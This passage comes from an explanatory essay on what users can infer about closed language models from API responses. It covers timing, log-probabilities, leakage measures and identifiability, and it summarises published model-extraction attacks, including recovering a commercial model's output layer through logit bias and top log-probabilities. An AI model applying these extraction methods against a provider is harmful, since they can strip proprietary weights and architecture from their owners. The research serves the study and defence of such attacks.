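# What a user can infer about an AI model from its responses

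## What users see and what providers keep hidden

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies run their most capable models on their own servers and sell access through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model. Customers have black-box access, meaning they choose the inputs and observe the responses but cannot see the code or the numbers inside the model. The responses depend on those numbers, so an observer can learn something about them. Information leakage is the reduction in an observer's uncertainty about a hidden fact from seeing a system's outputs or behaviour. Some research on leakage concerns users' private data or the texts a model learned from. Other research concerns the model's size, how its makers built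 it and what it can do.

### One exchange

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, gives an example in which a user sends GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship model, the request "Say hello in one sentence." The model answers "Hello! How can I assist you today?" The user also receives a longer record with the model's name, the time, the reason the text stopped and a field for a refusal, which is empty here. The record also counts the tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes, with 19 in the prompt and 10 in the answer. If the user asks, it can include log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. At the prices listed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, this exchange would cost about a twentieth of a cent.

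The example is an illustration and probably not a log of a real call. Its timestamp is from March 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced the model on 17 November 2026, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (*OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). Its fields are still the ones a customer gets.

A user with a clock can also measure the delay before the first token arrives and the number of tokens per second after that. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, publishes such figures. Its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a 214-second wait for the first token of the answer when GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of September 2026, runs at its highest effort setting. Output speed at that setting was 54 tokens per second. At the lowest setting, Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 2.46 seconds.

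A model's list price and the cost of running a task on it can also change by different amounts. OpenAI cut its input and output prices by 20% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the cost of one benchmark task at the highest setting fell by 36%, from $6.24 to $4.00, in the Artificial Analysis figures that Mynavi News quotes. A user who recorded only the list price would miss much of the drop in task cost.

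### From prompt to response

None of these readings includes the model's size or design. Their usefulness as evidence depends on how a model turns a prompt into a response. Nearly all current language models do this with the same basic architecture, the transformer.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reports a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. That length is called the hidden dimension, or width, and ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 across the LLaMA models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from the vectors of earlier tokens into every vector,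 and the layer then transforms each vector separately. The numbers that control these operations are the model's parameters. They are set during training, and "model size" usually means how many there are.

After the last layer the model takes the final vector, *h*, and multiplies it by an output matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each hidden dimension:

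*z* = *Wh*

Each entry of *z* is a logit, a raw score for one possible next token. In the largest LLaMA model *W* alone holds 32,000 × 8,192, or about 262 million, of some 65 billion parameters. A function known as softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the tokens' probabilities more equal. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and about 51%, 31% and 19% at temperature 2. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different responses.

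The work has two stages. In prefill, the server processes the whole prompt, and it can handle the tokens in parallel because it has them all from the start. In decode, it generates tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. The delay before the first token therefore mostly reflects prefill, along with any wait for a free machine and the time to cross the network, while tokens per second reflect decode. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, measured how the delay before the first token grows with prompt length in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

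Reasoning models generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens to work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI withholds the text of these reasoning tokens but reports their number and bills them as output. An answer on the company's user forum, under the heading *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens and a visible answer of 300, for which the customer pays for about 3,300. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, that comes to 13 cents, 12 of them for text the customer never sees. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* similarly advises developers who run gpt-oss, the models whose weights OpenAI has released, to keep the raw reasoning from end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions.

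Hidden reasoning also explains most of the gap between 2.46 and 214 seconds. At 54 tokens per second, the model can decode about 11,500 reasoning tokens in the 214 seconds before its answer starts. Anyone who mistook that delay for prefill time would greatly underestimate the model's speed.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has two sizes: its total number of parameters and the number active for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas an MoE model contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. An MoE model with 500 billion parameters in total might use only 50 billion on any given token. Its owner must store all 500 billion, but the arithmetic per token is closer to that of a dense model with 50 billion. A question about such a model's size is therefore ambiguous, and a given piece of evidence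 may bear on one of the two numbers and hardly at all on the other.

### What providers withhold

Providers publish some facts that customers need to write software. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens (the most text the model can take into account at once), a limit of 128,000 output tokens, prices, and a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. OpenAI and several of its rivals do not disclose the total or active parameter count, the hidden dimension, the depth, whether the model is dense or MoE, the details of the training data, or the hardware.

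OpenAI set out this policy in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer that learned from public and licensed data and then from human feedback, but it contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" or the construction of the dataset. OpenAI briefly gives two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. It also said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness. Carlini and colleagues elaborate on both reasons, explaining that the models are expensive to train and are easier to attack when more information is available. They also point out that Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2.

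Disclosure has not improved much since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a scorecard of what AI developers disclose, covers 13 companies. They averaged 40 points out of 100, a marked decline from the year before, as Stanford University (2025) reported. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company can publish some of this information and still score zero, because a single indicator covers input and output types, size, components and architecture. The scores are for models that have since been replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the newer GPT-6 Astra either, as Artificial Analysis notes.

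Other developers release their models' weights (the parameters themselves), so anyone can count them. These open-weight models are very useful for studying closed ones, because researchers can test a method on a model for which the answer is known before applying it to one for which it isn't.

### Four levels of access

How much a user can infer depends heavily on what the API returns. The published methods assume four levels of access, from weak to strong.

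1. Text only. The observer sends prompts and reads what comes back, refusals included. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, works at this level and assumes no knowledge of probabilities, training data or settings. Repetition can partly make up for the missing probabilities. If an observer sends the same prompt a thousand times, a token with a probability of 1% will turn up as the next token about ten times. A token with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not turn up at all.

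2. Text with timing. The observer also runs a clock. Timing is a side channel, evidence from how a system runs as opposed to what it says, and Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, remark that providers cannot easily hide it. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, assumed for their analysis that an attacker learns nothing from timing.

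3. The log-probability of the one token produced. The API reports a number for the token that the model generated, and nothing about the tokens it could have generated instead. This is much better than counting. A rare token has to appear only once for the observer to read off its probability, where an estimate from frequencies would take many appearances. Ellis and colleagues treat this as the least information about probabilities that fits current APIs.

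4. Top log-probabilities with logit bias. The API lists the most likely tokens at each position with their log-probabilities, and it lets the user add a chosen amount, the logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens before the softmax. Each feature is useful to ordinary programmers. In combination they expose nearly everything, because a user can push an unlikely token up into the list, read its score and correct for the push. By working through the vocabulary a few tokens at a time, the user can reconstruct the whole set of logits for a prompt. Carlini and colleagues had access of this kind in 2024, before OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

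What paying customers can access today is less clear than the list suggests. Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers now expose only the single log-probability and no longer allow logit bias. Yet OpenAI still documents both stronger features, with up to 20 top log-probabilities per position and a bias from −100 to 100. According to the same documentation, support differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, so the flagship may not accept every setting listed. Flagships do appear to accept fewer settings. LiteLLM, a vendor of software that routes requests to many providers' models, reports that GPT-6 Astra takes no temperature setting while reasoning is on, and OpenAI does not let users turn reasoning off for that model. Its users therefore cannot flatten the distribution to see rarer tokens. Outsiders may get only text and timing from some of the strongest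 models.

### Who wants to know

The most obvious reason for providers to hide these details is competition. Training a large model is expensive, and a rival who knew the width, depth and size of a successful one could skip some costly experiments. Knowing the width alone would help a little, since wider models tend to have more parameters, and comparing the widths of several models would indicate their relative sizes.

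Attackers want the same facts as a step toward something else. Researchers call attempts to rebuild all or part of a private model from its responses "model stealing". On present evidence, knowing the architecture helps attackers only modestly. Carlini and colleagues claim only that recovering one layer makes the model slightly less of a black box and might be useful in later attacks. They found it more striking that an outsider could recover any of a commercial model's parameters.

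Customers care about a model's size because it largely determines how much memory and computation the model needs, and therefore its running cost and speed. Nikolić argues that of two models with similar results, the smaller is preferable. Customers who pay by the token notice the effect of size only through the price, but the provider has an interest in hiding the parameter count because, as Nikolić observes, this keeps outsiders from checking what the service costs to run.

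Auditors and forensic investigators sometimes have to examine an API without knowing which model is behind it, which Ellis and colleagues give as one motive for their work. Auditors also depend on what companies tell them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index submitted their own reports. Auditors could check such statements against estimates drawn from a model's responses.

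When a closed model beats an open one, researchers outside the company cannot tell without its parameter count whether the cause is a better algorithm, better data or simply more parameters. An approximate count would be enough. Nikolić considers the difference between 30 and 32 billion parameters of little consequence and looks for gaps of 40%, 60% or more, which make a real difference to the cost of running a model.

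## Why a response carries information about its sender

An observer, such as a customer, rival or auditor, can learn something about a hidden model from its responses if the models that might be behind the API respond differently to a prompt and the observer knows something about how they differ. Either condition can fail. When both hold, a response reduces the observer's uncertainty about which model sent it on average, although a particular response can increase it.

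A response helps identify which model sent it only if the candidate models respond differently to that prompt. Two flagship models asked to say hello in one sentence will produce much the same greeting, so the observer learns almost nothing about which one replied, even if the models differ greatly on other prompts. If two models compute exactly the same function, no prompt will distinguish them.

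The observer also needs some knowledge of how each model behaves. Suppose someone knows that one of two models, A and B, is good at hard questions and the other is bad at them, but doesn't know which is which. A run of correct answers would convince this observer that the stronger model is responding, but the probability that it is A would still be one half. Observers usually get this knowledge by testing models whose identity they already know, such as open-weight ones.

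### How much one answer is worth

Information theory puts a number on the reduction. Let *M* be the model behind the API, *x* the prompt and *Y* the response. The observer's uncertainty before the response is the Shannon entropy of *M*, in bits:

*H*(*M*) = Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ [1/*p*(*m*)]

Two equally likely candidates give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. After a response, the observer revises the probabilities by Bayes' theorem and computes the entropy again. The average of this new entropy over all possible responses is *H*(*M* | *Y*, *x*), and the mutual information between model and response, given the prompt, is the difference:

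*I*(*M*; *Y* | *x*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *Y*, *x*)

It is never negative. It is zero only if all the candidates have the same probability of giving each response.

Suppose an observer is equally likely to be talking to either of two models. The stronger one answers a certain kind of hard question correctly 80% of the time and the weaker one 20% of the time. A correct answer to one such question raises the probability that the observer is talking to the stronger model from 50% to 80%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 20%. Either way, the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits, so one answer yields about 0.28 bits of information about which model it is.

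One answer is weak evidence, but several together can be strong. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the stronger model by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each wrong answer divides them by 4. Eight right out of ten therefore gives odds of 4⁸/4² = 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. The weaker model would get eight or more right only about once in 13,000 sets of ten. This calculation assumes that a given model's answers to the ten questions are independent, so it doesn't apply to ten rewordings of a single question, which would provide little more evidence than asking it once.

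A single response can also leave an observer less certain. Suppose the observer starts out 90% sure of the stronger model, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. A wrong answer lowers that confidence to 69% and raises the entropy to 0.89 bits. A correct answer raises the confidence to 97% and lowers the entropy to 0.18 bits. On these assumptions, 74% of answers will be correct, so the entropy falls to 0.36 bits on average and the observer gains about 0.10 bits of information.

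The gain is smaller than 0.28 bits because the observer had less to learn. How much a response leaks thus depends partly on what the observer believed beforehand, and there may be no good way to choose those starting probabilities. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), mentions that researchers who study anonymity on networks avoid this problem by using the channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any starting probabilities would give. For the two models here, it is 0.28 bits, at even odds.

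All of this assumes that the observer has the right response rates for each model. If the weaker model's training data included the ten questions, it might also get eight of them right, and the observer would calculate the same odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of the wrong model. Mutual information doesn't account for that mistake, because it measures what an observer with the correct rates would learn.

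### The chance of naming the right model

Smith works on quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much of a program's secret input an outsider can work out from its public output. Mutual information was close to becoming the field's standard measure when he objected to it. An attacker with one guess at a secret cares about the probability that the guess is right, and Smith showed that mutual information can be a poor guide to it.

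His argument compares two small programs that each take a secret whole number as input. The secret is equally likely to be any of the 65,536 numbers that fit in 16 bits. The first program prints the secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the secret's last three binary digits. Measured by mutual information, the second program leaks more, 3 bits against about 2.17. But an attacker who sees its output has only one chance in 8,192 of guessing the secret, whereas the first program reveals the secret one time in eight.

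Smith's alternative starts from what he calls vulnerability, the probability that the best single guess is right. Before any response this is the probability of the likeliest candidate, *V*(*M*) = max *p*(*m*). After a response it is the average success of the best guess:

*V*(*M* | *Y*, *x*) = Σ over *y* of maxₘ *p*(*m*) *p*(*y* | *m*, *x*)

The min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the ratio *V*(*M* | *Y*, *x*) / *V*(*M*). One bit of leakage means the response doubled the observer's chance of naming the right model.

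The two measures give different results even with just four equally likely models, A, B, C and D. Suppose the observer asks either about a recent event that only A's training data covers, or about a slightly older event that both A's and B's training data cover. Assume for simplicity that a model describes an event if its training data covers it, and otherwise doesn't make up a description.

| Question | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Right in one guess | Right within two guesses |
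|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event that only A knows | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 50% | 75% |
| Event that A and B know | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |

Both questions double the chance of a correct single guess, from 25% to 50%. The question about the recent event identifies A with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three candidates, while the question about the older event always leaves two. An observer with two guesses should ask about the older event. An auditor who needs certainty before accusing a provider of substituting a model should ask about the recent one, since the older one never provides certainty. Smith makes a similar point about a similar pair of programs and accepts that no single number can measure every kind of threat.

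Smith's measure, min-entropy leakage, can be zero even when a response is informative. The observer in the earlier example, who was 90% sure of the stronger model, would still guess that model after either a right or a wrong answer. The chance of guessing correctly therefore stays at 90%, and the min-entropy leakage is exactly zero. But the mutual information is 0.10 bits, and after several wrong answers the observer would change the guess.

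Min-entropy leakage for individual tests also doesn't show how much they will reveal together. With 1,024 equally likely models, a test for whether the model is one particular candidate has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit, and so does a test that divides the candidates into two equal halves. Ten well-chosen halving tests identify the model, while ten single-candidate tests raise the chance of a correct guess only to 11 in 1,024, about 1%. Smith himself raised this concern, using password guesses and binary search as examples. Mutual information distinguishes the two kinds of test, giving 1 bit for a halving test and about 0.01 bits for a single-candidate test. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the choice between the two measures as a longstanding debate. Mutual information is generally more useful for narrowing down a model over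 many prompts, but the probability of a correct guess is the relevant measure for someone who has to name the model now.

### When nothing leaks

Responses reveal nothing about a secret if the probability of each response to each prompt is the same whatever the secret is. Computer scientists call this condition noninterference. An API that returned the same sentence to every prompt would satisfy it but would not be useful.

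Useful systems often can't meet the condition, because their purpose is to reveal something that depends on the secret. In *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, Smith (2011) gives the example of an election, where individual votes are private but the result has to be public. If six people each vote for one of two candidates at random, an outsider has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing how all six voted. Seeing the tally raises that chance to 7 in 64 on average. The only way to prevent this is to withhold the result. Smith calls such "small" leaks unavoidable in practical systems.

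A language model's capability is like the tally in this respect. Capability at a kind of question here means the probability of answering it correctly. By definition, then, two models that differ in capability differ in how often they give correct answers, and an observer who can tell right answers from wrong ones will learn something from them. To remove the difference, the provider of the stronger model would have to make it answer as badly as the weaker one. A provider can therefore hide a capability from customers only by withholding it from them.

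This argument applies only to questions on which the models differ, so a user can't use a sum that every model gets right to tell which is best at sums. And a correct answer is evidence about the whole system behind the API, which may include a search engine or a second model that checks the work.

What counts as a correct answer does not depend on a model's architecture, such as its number of layers or the width of its vectors. Two models with different architectures could in principle give every response with the same probability. Users could not then tell from the text which architecture produced it, and customers of both models would get equally good answers.

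### From architecture to text

A model's architecture affects its text only by way of the function that the model computes, meaning the rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt. Call the architecture *A*, the function *F* and the text of any number of responses *Y*. These form a chain:

*A* → *F* → *Y*

The architecture affects the text only through *F*. The only other step is drawing tokens at random, which works the same way for any two models with the same probabilities.

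A theorem called the data-processing inequality sets a limit on what can come through such a chain:

*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *F*)

The proof is short. The information that *F* and *Y* together carry about *A* can be split in two ways:

*I*(*A*; *F*, *Y*) = *I*(*A*; *F*) + *I*(*A*; *Y* | *F*) = *I*(*A*; *Y*) + *I*(*A*; *F* | *Y*)

The term *I*(*A*; *Y* | *F*) is zero, because the text adds nothing about the architecture for someone who already knows the function. The term *I*(*A*; *F* | *Y*) can't be negative. So *I*(*A*; *Y*) is at most *I*(*A*; *F*).

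Suppose a model has one of four equally likely architectures, where the first two compute one function and the other two compute another. Identifying the architecture takes 2 bits of information, but knowing the function provides only 1. An observer therefore couldn't distinguish two architectures that compute the same function, however many prompts they sent or however they analysed the answers.

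The same inequality explains why some levels of access reveal more about a model than others. The text and the top log-probabilities both derive from the model's full set of logits, so an observer can't learn more about the model from either than from the logits.

Timing can carry information outside the chain, because response time depends on how much arithmetic the model does and on the machines that do it, and two models can compute the same function at very different speeds. If the two architectures in each pair above ran at steady but different speeds, a user who timed the responses could tell them apart and recover all 2 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only what passes through *F*. In practice, server load and the choice of hardware also affect timing, so an observer would have to allow for them.

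The inequality sets an upper limit on how much an observer can learn, but it doesn't establish how close an observer can get to that limit. Smith says his analysis is information-theoretic and ignores how much computation an observer would need. An output may completely determine a secret that nobody has a practical way to work out.

### Signs that nobody meant to send

Philosophers and social scientists had noticed much earlier that people reveal things without saying them. Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two uses of "mean". In "Those spots meant measles", the spots have natural meaning. Nobody meant anything by them, and adding that the patient didn't have measles would be a contradiction. In "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full", the rings have nonnatural meaning. The conductor meant something by them, and he may have been mistaken.

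According to Grice, a speaker nonnaturally means something only if they intend to make an audience believe something, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. He compares showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man to showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something, since it might otherwise be a doodle.

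A model's statement that it is GPT-6 Astra resembles Grice's example of a bus conductor's rings, which mean that the bus is full, at least in that it can be false. The model's delays and mistakes are more like his example of spots that mean measles. So a user can treat a model's responses as evidence without deciding whether it has intentions. The fit with Grice isn't exact, because natural meaning in his sense guarantees the fact. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, whereas a correct answer to a hard question only makes it more probable that the model is strong.

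People can also arrange natural signs. In another of Grice's examples, someone leaves a man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect the man. The handkerchief works as evidence only because the detective doesn't realise that someone planted it.

The sociologist Erving Goffman took up this kind of management in the 1950s. His book *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* distinguishes the expressions a person gives, chiefly in words, from those the person gives off, which others treat as symptoms. Observers use the expressions they think a person can't control to check the ones the person can. On the Shetland island where Goffman did fieldwork, a crofter's wife would serve local dishes to a visitor from the mainland and listen politely to his praise while watching how quickly he lifted his fork and how eagerly he chewed.

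People who know that others are watching may start to control these signs too. Islanders liked to watch from their dark cottages as a neighbour put on a friendly expression just before reaching the door. Some neighbours realised this and put on the expression while still far from the house. Goffman calls the result an information game, a potentially endless cycle of concealment and discovery. He thought the observer would usually keep the advantage, because people seem better at seeing through a calculated performance than at giving one.

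Similarly, a provider controls the name on its product but has more trouble controlling the product's characteristic errors. Goffman's confidence in the observer is harder to apply here, though, because it was an impression about people face to face, who can't rewrite their expressions before anyone sees them. A provider can use software to edit text, round numbers or delay a response, and can apply the same rule to every customer. Whether the observer keeps the advantage depends on what the rule covers.

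Watzlawick, Beavin and Jackson make a stronger and more famous claim in *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967), that one cannot not communicate. They reason from the premise that all behaviour in the presence of others is communication. On that view, a passenger who stares at the floor of a train has told the other passengers to leave him alone.

*The Big Misunderstanding* (Godat and Czerny, 2021) reports that Wiener and colleagues corrected the premise that all behaviour is communication in 1972, by separating communicative from informative behaviour. Someone who mimes a telephone while talking about a call is communicating, but someone who scratches a mosquito bite is only giving onlookers evidence that it itches. Janet Bavelas, who was one of the book's three authors under the name Beavin, accepted the correction but pointed out that the conclusion could still be true without the premise.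 Even if much behaviour isn't communication, people may still be unable to avoid communicating something when they are with others.

The objection doesn't affect the argument about leakage, which requires only that behaviour be informative, but it does contain a useful warning. Godat and Czerny complain that popular books on body language assign fixed meanings to postures. Such books treat crossed arms as a sign of rejection, when the person may just be cold. An observer makes the same mistake by attributing a model's fondness for some phrase to its size without checking the habits of models whose size is known. Godat and Czerny advise asking the person, which works less well when the equivalent is asking a company that has decided not to answer.

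### Silence and refusal

The absence of a response can be evidence. Beach (1990), in *On (Not) Observing Behavior Interactionally*, considers someone who says "Hi" in a corridor and gets no reply. People notice the silence and draw conclusions from it because a greeting calls for a return greeting. They wouldn't draw conclusions from the silence of a stranger they hadn't greeted.

For measuring leakage, a refusal or an empty reply is another value of *Y*. If one model refuses a certain request 60% of the time and another refuses it 10% of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds of the first model by six. If a network failure is equally likely with both, a lost connection does not change the odds.

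To calculate this, the observer has to know how often each candidate stays silent. Economists showed how to infer this from the candidates' interests alone. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about a product and concludes that buyers should expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year, and economists now call it unravelling.

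Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and each seller can prove its product's quality for free. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would assume the average quality, 50, so every seller above 50 would gain by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers would then average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too, and then those above 12.5. In the end, only the seller with the worst product has no reason to disclose, so buyers can infer from a seller's silence that its product is the worst.

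This result needs several conditions. Disclosure must cost nothing, or some sellers will stay silent to avoid the cost. If proof costs the equivalent of 10 points of quality, every seller below 20 stays silent, and the average quality of silent sellers is 10. Buyers must also be sure that the seller knows the quality. If half of all sellers don't know their own quality, informed sellers below about 41 can stay silent and pass as uninformed, and buyers will expect a quality of about 41 from a silent seller. Sellers must also be unable to lie, all of them must want buyers to think their quality is higher, and buyers must draw the inference from silence.

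Parameter counts fail most of these tests. OpenAI gave competition as one reason for withholding GPT-4's size, so disclosure has a downside. Outsiders can't easily verify a count. It also isn't clear whether a high or low count is more flattering, since a large model may suggest ability and a small one efficiency. A company's silence about size is therefore weak evidence that the number is unflattering. If the company's policy is to withhold the size of every model, its silence about a new one is no evidence of that model's size.

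Benchmark scores come closer to meeting the conditions. Higher scores are better, the company almost certainly knows its own result, and others can often run the same test. When a company leaves out a benchmark that all its rivals report, readers have some reason to suspect a poor score.

The argument applies poorly to a model's own refusals. A salesman keeps quiet to protect a sale, but a model that could do what the user asked may refuse because its developer has forbidden it to help.

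## What outputs can and cannot determine about a network

Outputs can't distinguish networks that compute the same function, so how much they reveal about a network's design depends on how many different networks compute it. Statisticians call a property identifiable if perfect knowledge of the outputs would determine its value. For example, the number of layers is identifiable if candidate networks with different numbers of layers never compute the same function.

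### Different networks with the same outputs

A neural network's outputs never fully determine its weights. Each layer of a simple network consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias and passes the sum through a nonlinear function called the activation. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* explains that swapping two units in a middle layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output for any input. A middle layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and all of them give the same outputs.

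Some activation functions add symmetries, which are changes to the weights and biases that leave the network's outputs the same. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, reversing the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights is one such change. Another common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't affect the outputs, so 6·ReLU(*x* + 2) equals 3·ReLU(2*x* + 4) for every *x*.

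These symmetries don't change the number of units or layers, so they don't hide a network's size, but duplicate units do. Suppose two units have the same incoming weights and bias, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 2 and 3. A single unit with an outgoing weight of 5 would have the same effect, so an observer couldn't tell whether the network has one such unit or two.

### Reconstructing small networks

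For some kinds of network, mathematicians have proved that such redundancy is exceptional. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that, under certain conditions, perfect knowledge of a tanh network's outputs determines the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights and biases, apart from the order of the units and the signs. This holds for networks with any number of layers. Fefferman and Markel list the conditions in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. No weight or bias may be zero, the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value, and the ratio of two weights that leave the same unit must not equal certain simple fractions. A network with randomly chosen weights would almost certainly meet all these conditions.

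The proof extends the network's function to complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points called poles. Each first-layer unit's poles are also evenly spaced, and their spacing and position give the unit's weight and bias, apart from the sign. Infinitely many second-layer poles cluster around each first-layer pole, and the pattern repeats with every further layer. Counting the levels of clustering gives the depth, and counting the separate series of poles around a point gives the number of units in a layer. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) mentions an independent proof that covers some other S-shaped activations.

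This result describes what the outputs contain but doesn't give an observer a practical procedure. ReLU networks are easier to analyze because their graphs consist of straight pieces. The graph of 3·ReLU(2*x* + 4) is flat until *x* = −2 and then rises with a slope of 6. From the kink, an observer learns its position and the change in slope, which is the product of the weights into and out of the unit. The observer can't tell 3 × 2 from 6 × 1, but by the scaling symmetry this makes no difference to the function.

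When a network has many inputs, the kinks of each first-layer unit form a flat surface. The surfaces of deeper units bend where they cross those of earlier layers. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that in almost all networks these surfaces bend nowhere else, so the bends show which units are in earlier layers. The sharpness of a bend gives the weight between the two units whose surfaces cross there. If the surfaces of every two connected units cross, and the function's formula changes at every surface, an observer can recover the architecture and all the hidden layers' weights, up to reordering and scaling.

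Rolnick and Körding also wrote an algorithm that finds the kinks by querying the network along random lines. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. They point out that their conditions fail in more than a few exceptional cases. For example, a second-layer unit with only negative weights and a negative bias never switches on, because ReLU outputs are never negative, and small changes to its weights don't change this. The unit adds parameters to the network without affecting any output.

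*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats recovering a network's weights from its outputs as code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers whose keys an attacker can't recover by choosing inputs and examining the outputs. Designers of neural networks had no such aim, so the three researchers thought it would be deeply surprising if networks resisted this kind of attack. Their method measures the change in slope at each kink in the network's output, works out the weights of the first layer, removes that layer's effect and moves on to the next. They extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits, with about 3 million queries in less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 parts in 100 million.

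This attack assumes that the observer knows the architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network uses 64-bit arithmetic and returns its output without rounding or other processing. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov regarded only their reliance on ReLU as fundamental and left the other assumptions for later work to remove. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), judging by its title, removes the assumption that the observer knows the architecture.

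### From small networks to language models

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why such attacks don't scale to commercial language models. The attacks find slopes by changing an input very slightly, but a language model accepts only tokens, and no token lies a millionth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Language models use activations other than ReLU. They also contain parts that the attacks couldn't handle, such as attention, normalisation layers (which rescale vectors to a standard length) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). APIs return numbers of limited precision. Finally, the models are far larger. The largest LLaMA model has about 650,000 times as many parameters as the digit reader, whose extraction took about 30 queries per parameter. At that rate, extracting the LLaMA model would take about 2 trillion queries.

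Two of these reasons have since become weaker. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites papers on extracting networks with other activations and models with softmax attention, which transformers use. It also cites attacks on networks that return only a label. Attacking an attention model is still far from attacking a model with tens of billions of parameters that accepts only tokens.

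Carlini and colleagues themselves recovered one layer of commercial models, the output matrix *W* that turns the final vector *h* into logits. Even this recovery could not be exact. For any invertible square matrix *S* of the right size,

*z* = *Wh* = (*WS*⁻¹)(*Sh*)

A model with the output matrix *WS*⁻¹ would therefore return the same logits if its earlier layers produced *Sh* instead of *h*. Carlini and colleagues proved that such earlier layers exist. A transformer's layers use matrix multiplication to read from the vector and write to it, so one can build *S* into the matrices that write and *S*⁻¹ into those that read.

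Normalisation narrows the choice of *S*, because stretching a vector before rescaling it generally gives a different result from stretching it afterwards. Rotations and reflections don't change a vector's length, so nearly all of them remain possible. For a LLaMA model with a width of 4,096, this leaves about 8.4 million numbers undetermined, out of the 131 million in *W*. The practical attack leaves twice as many undetermined, since the more exact method takes too much computation for large models. The width is the same whatever *S* is, so an observer can still recover it.

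Providers often store weights with only 4 or 8 bits each, which limits the values each weight can take. In principle this could resolve the ambiguity in *W*, because only one version of it might have entries that are all permitted values. Carlini and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research but note that finding that version is computationally intractable in general.

### Copying the behaviour without the design

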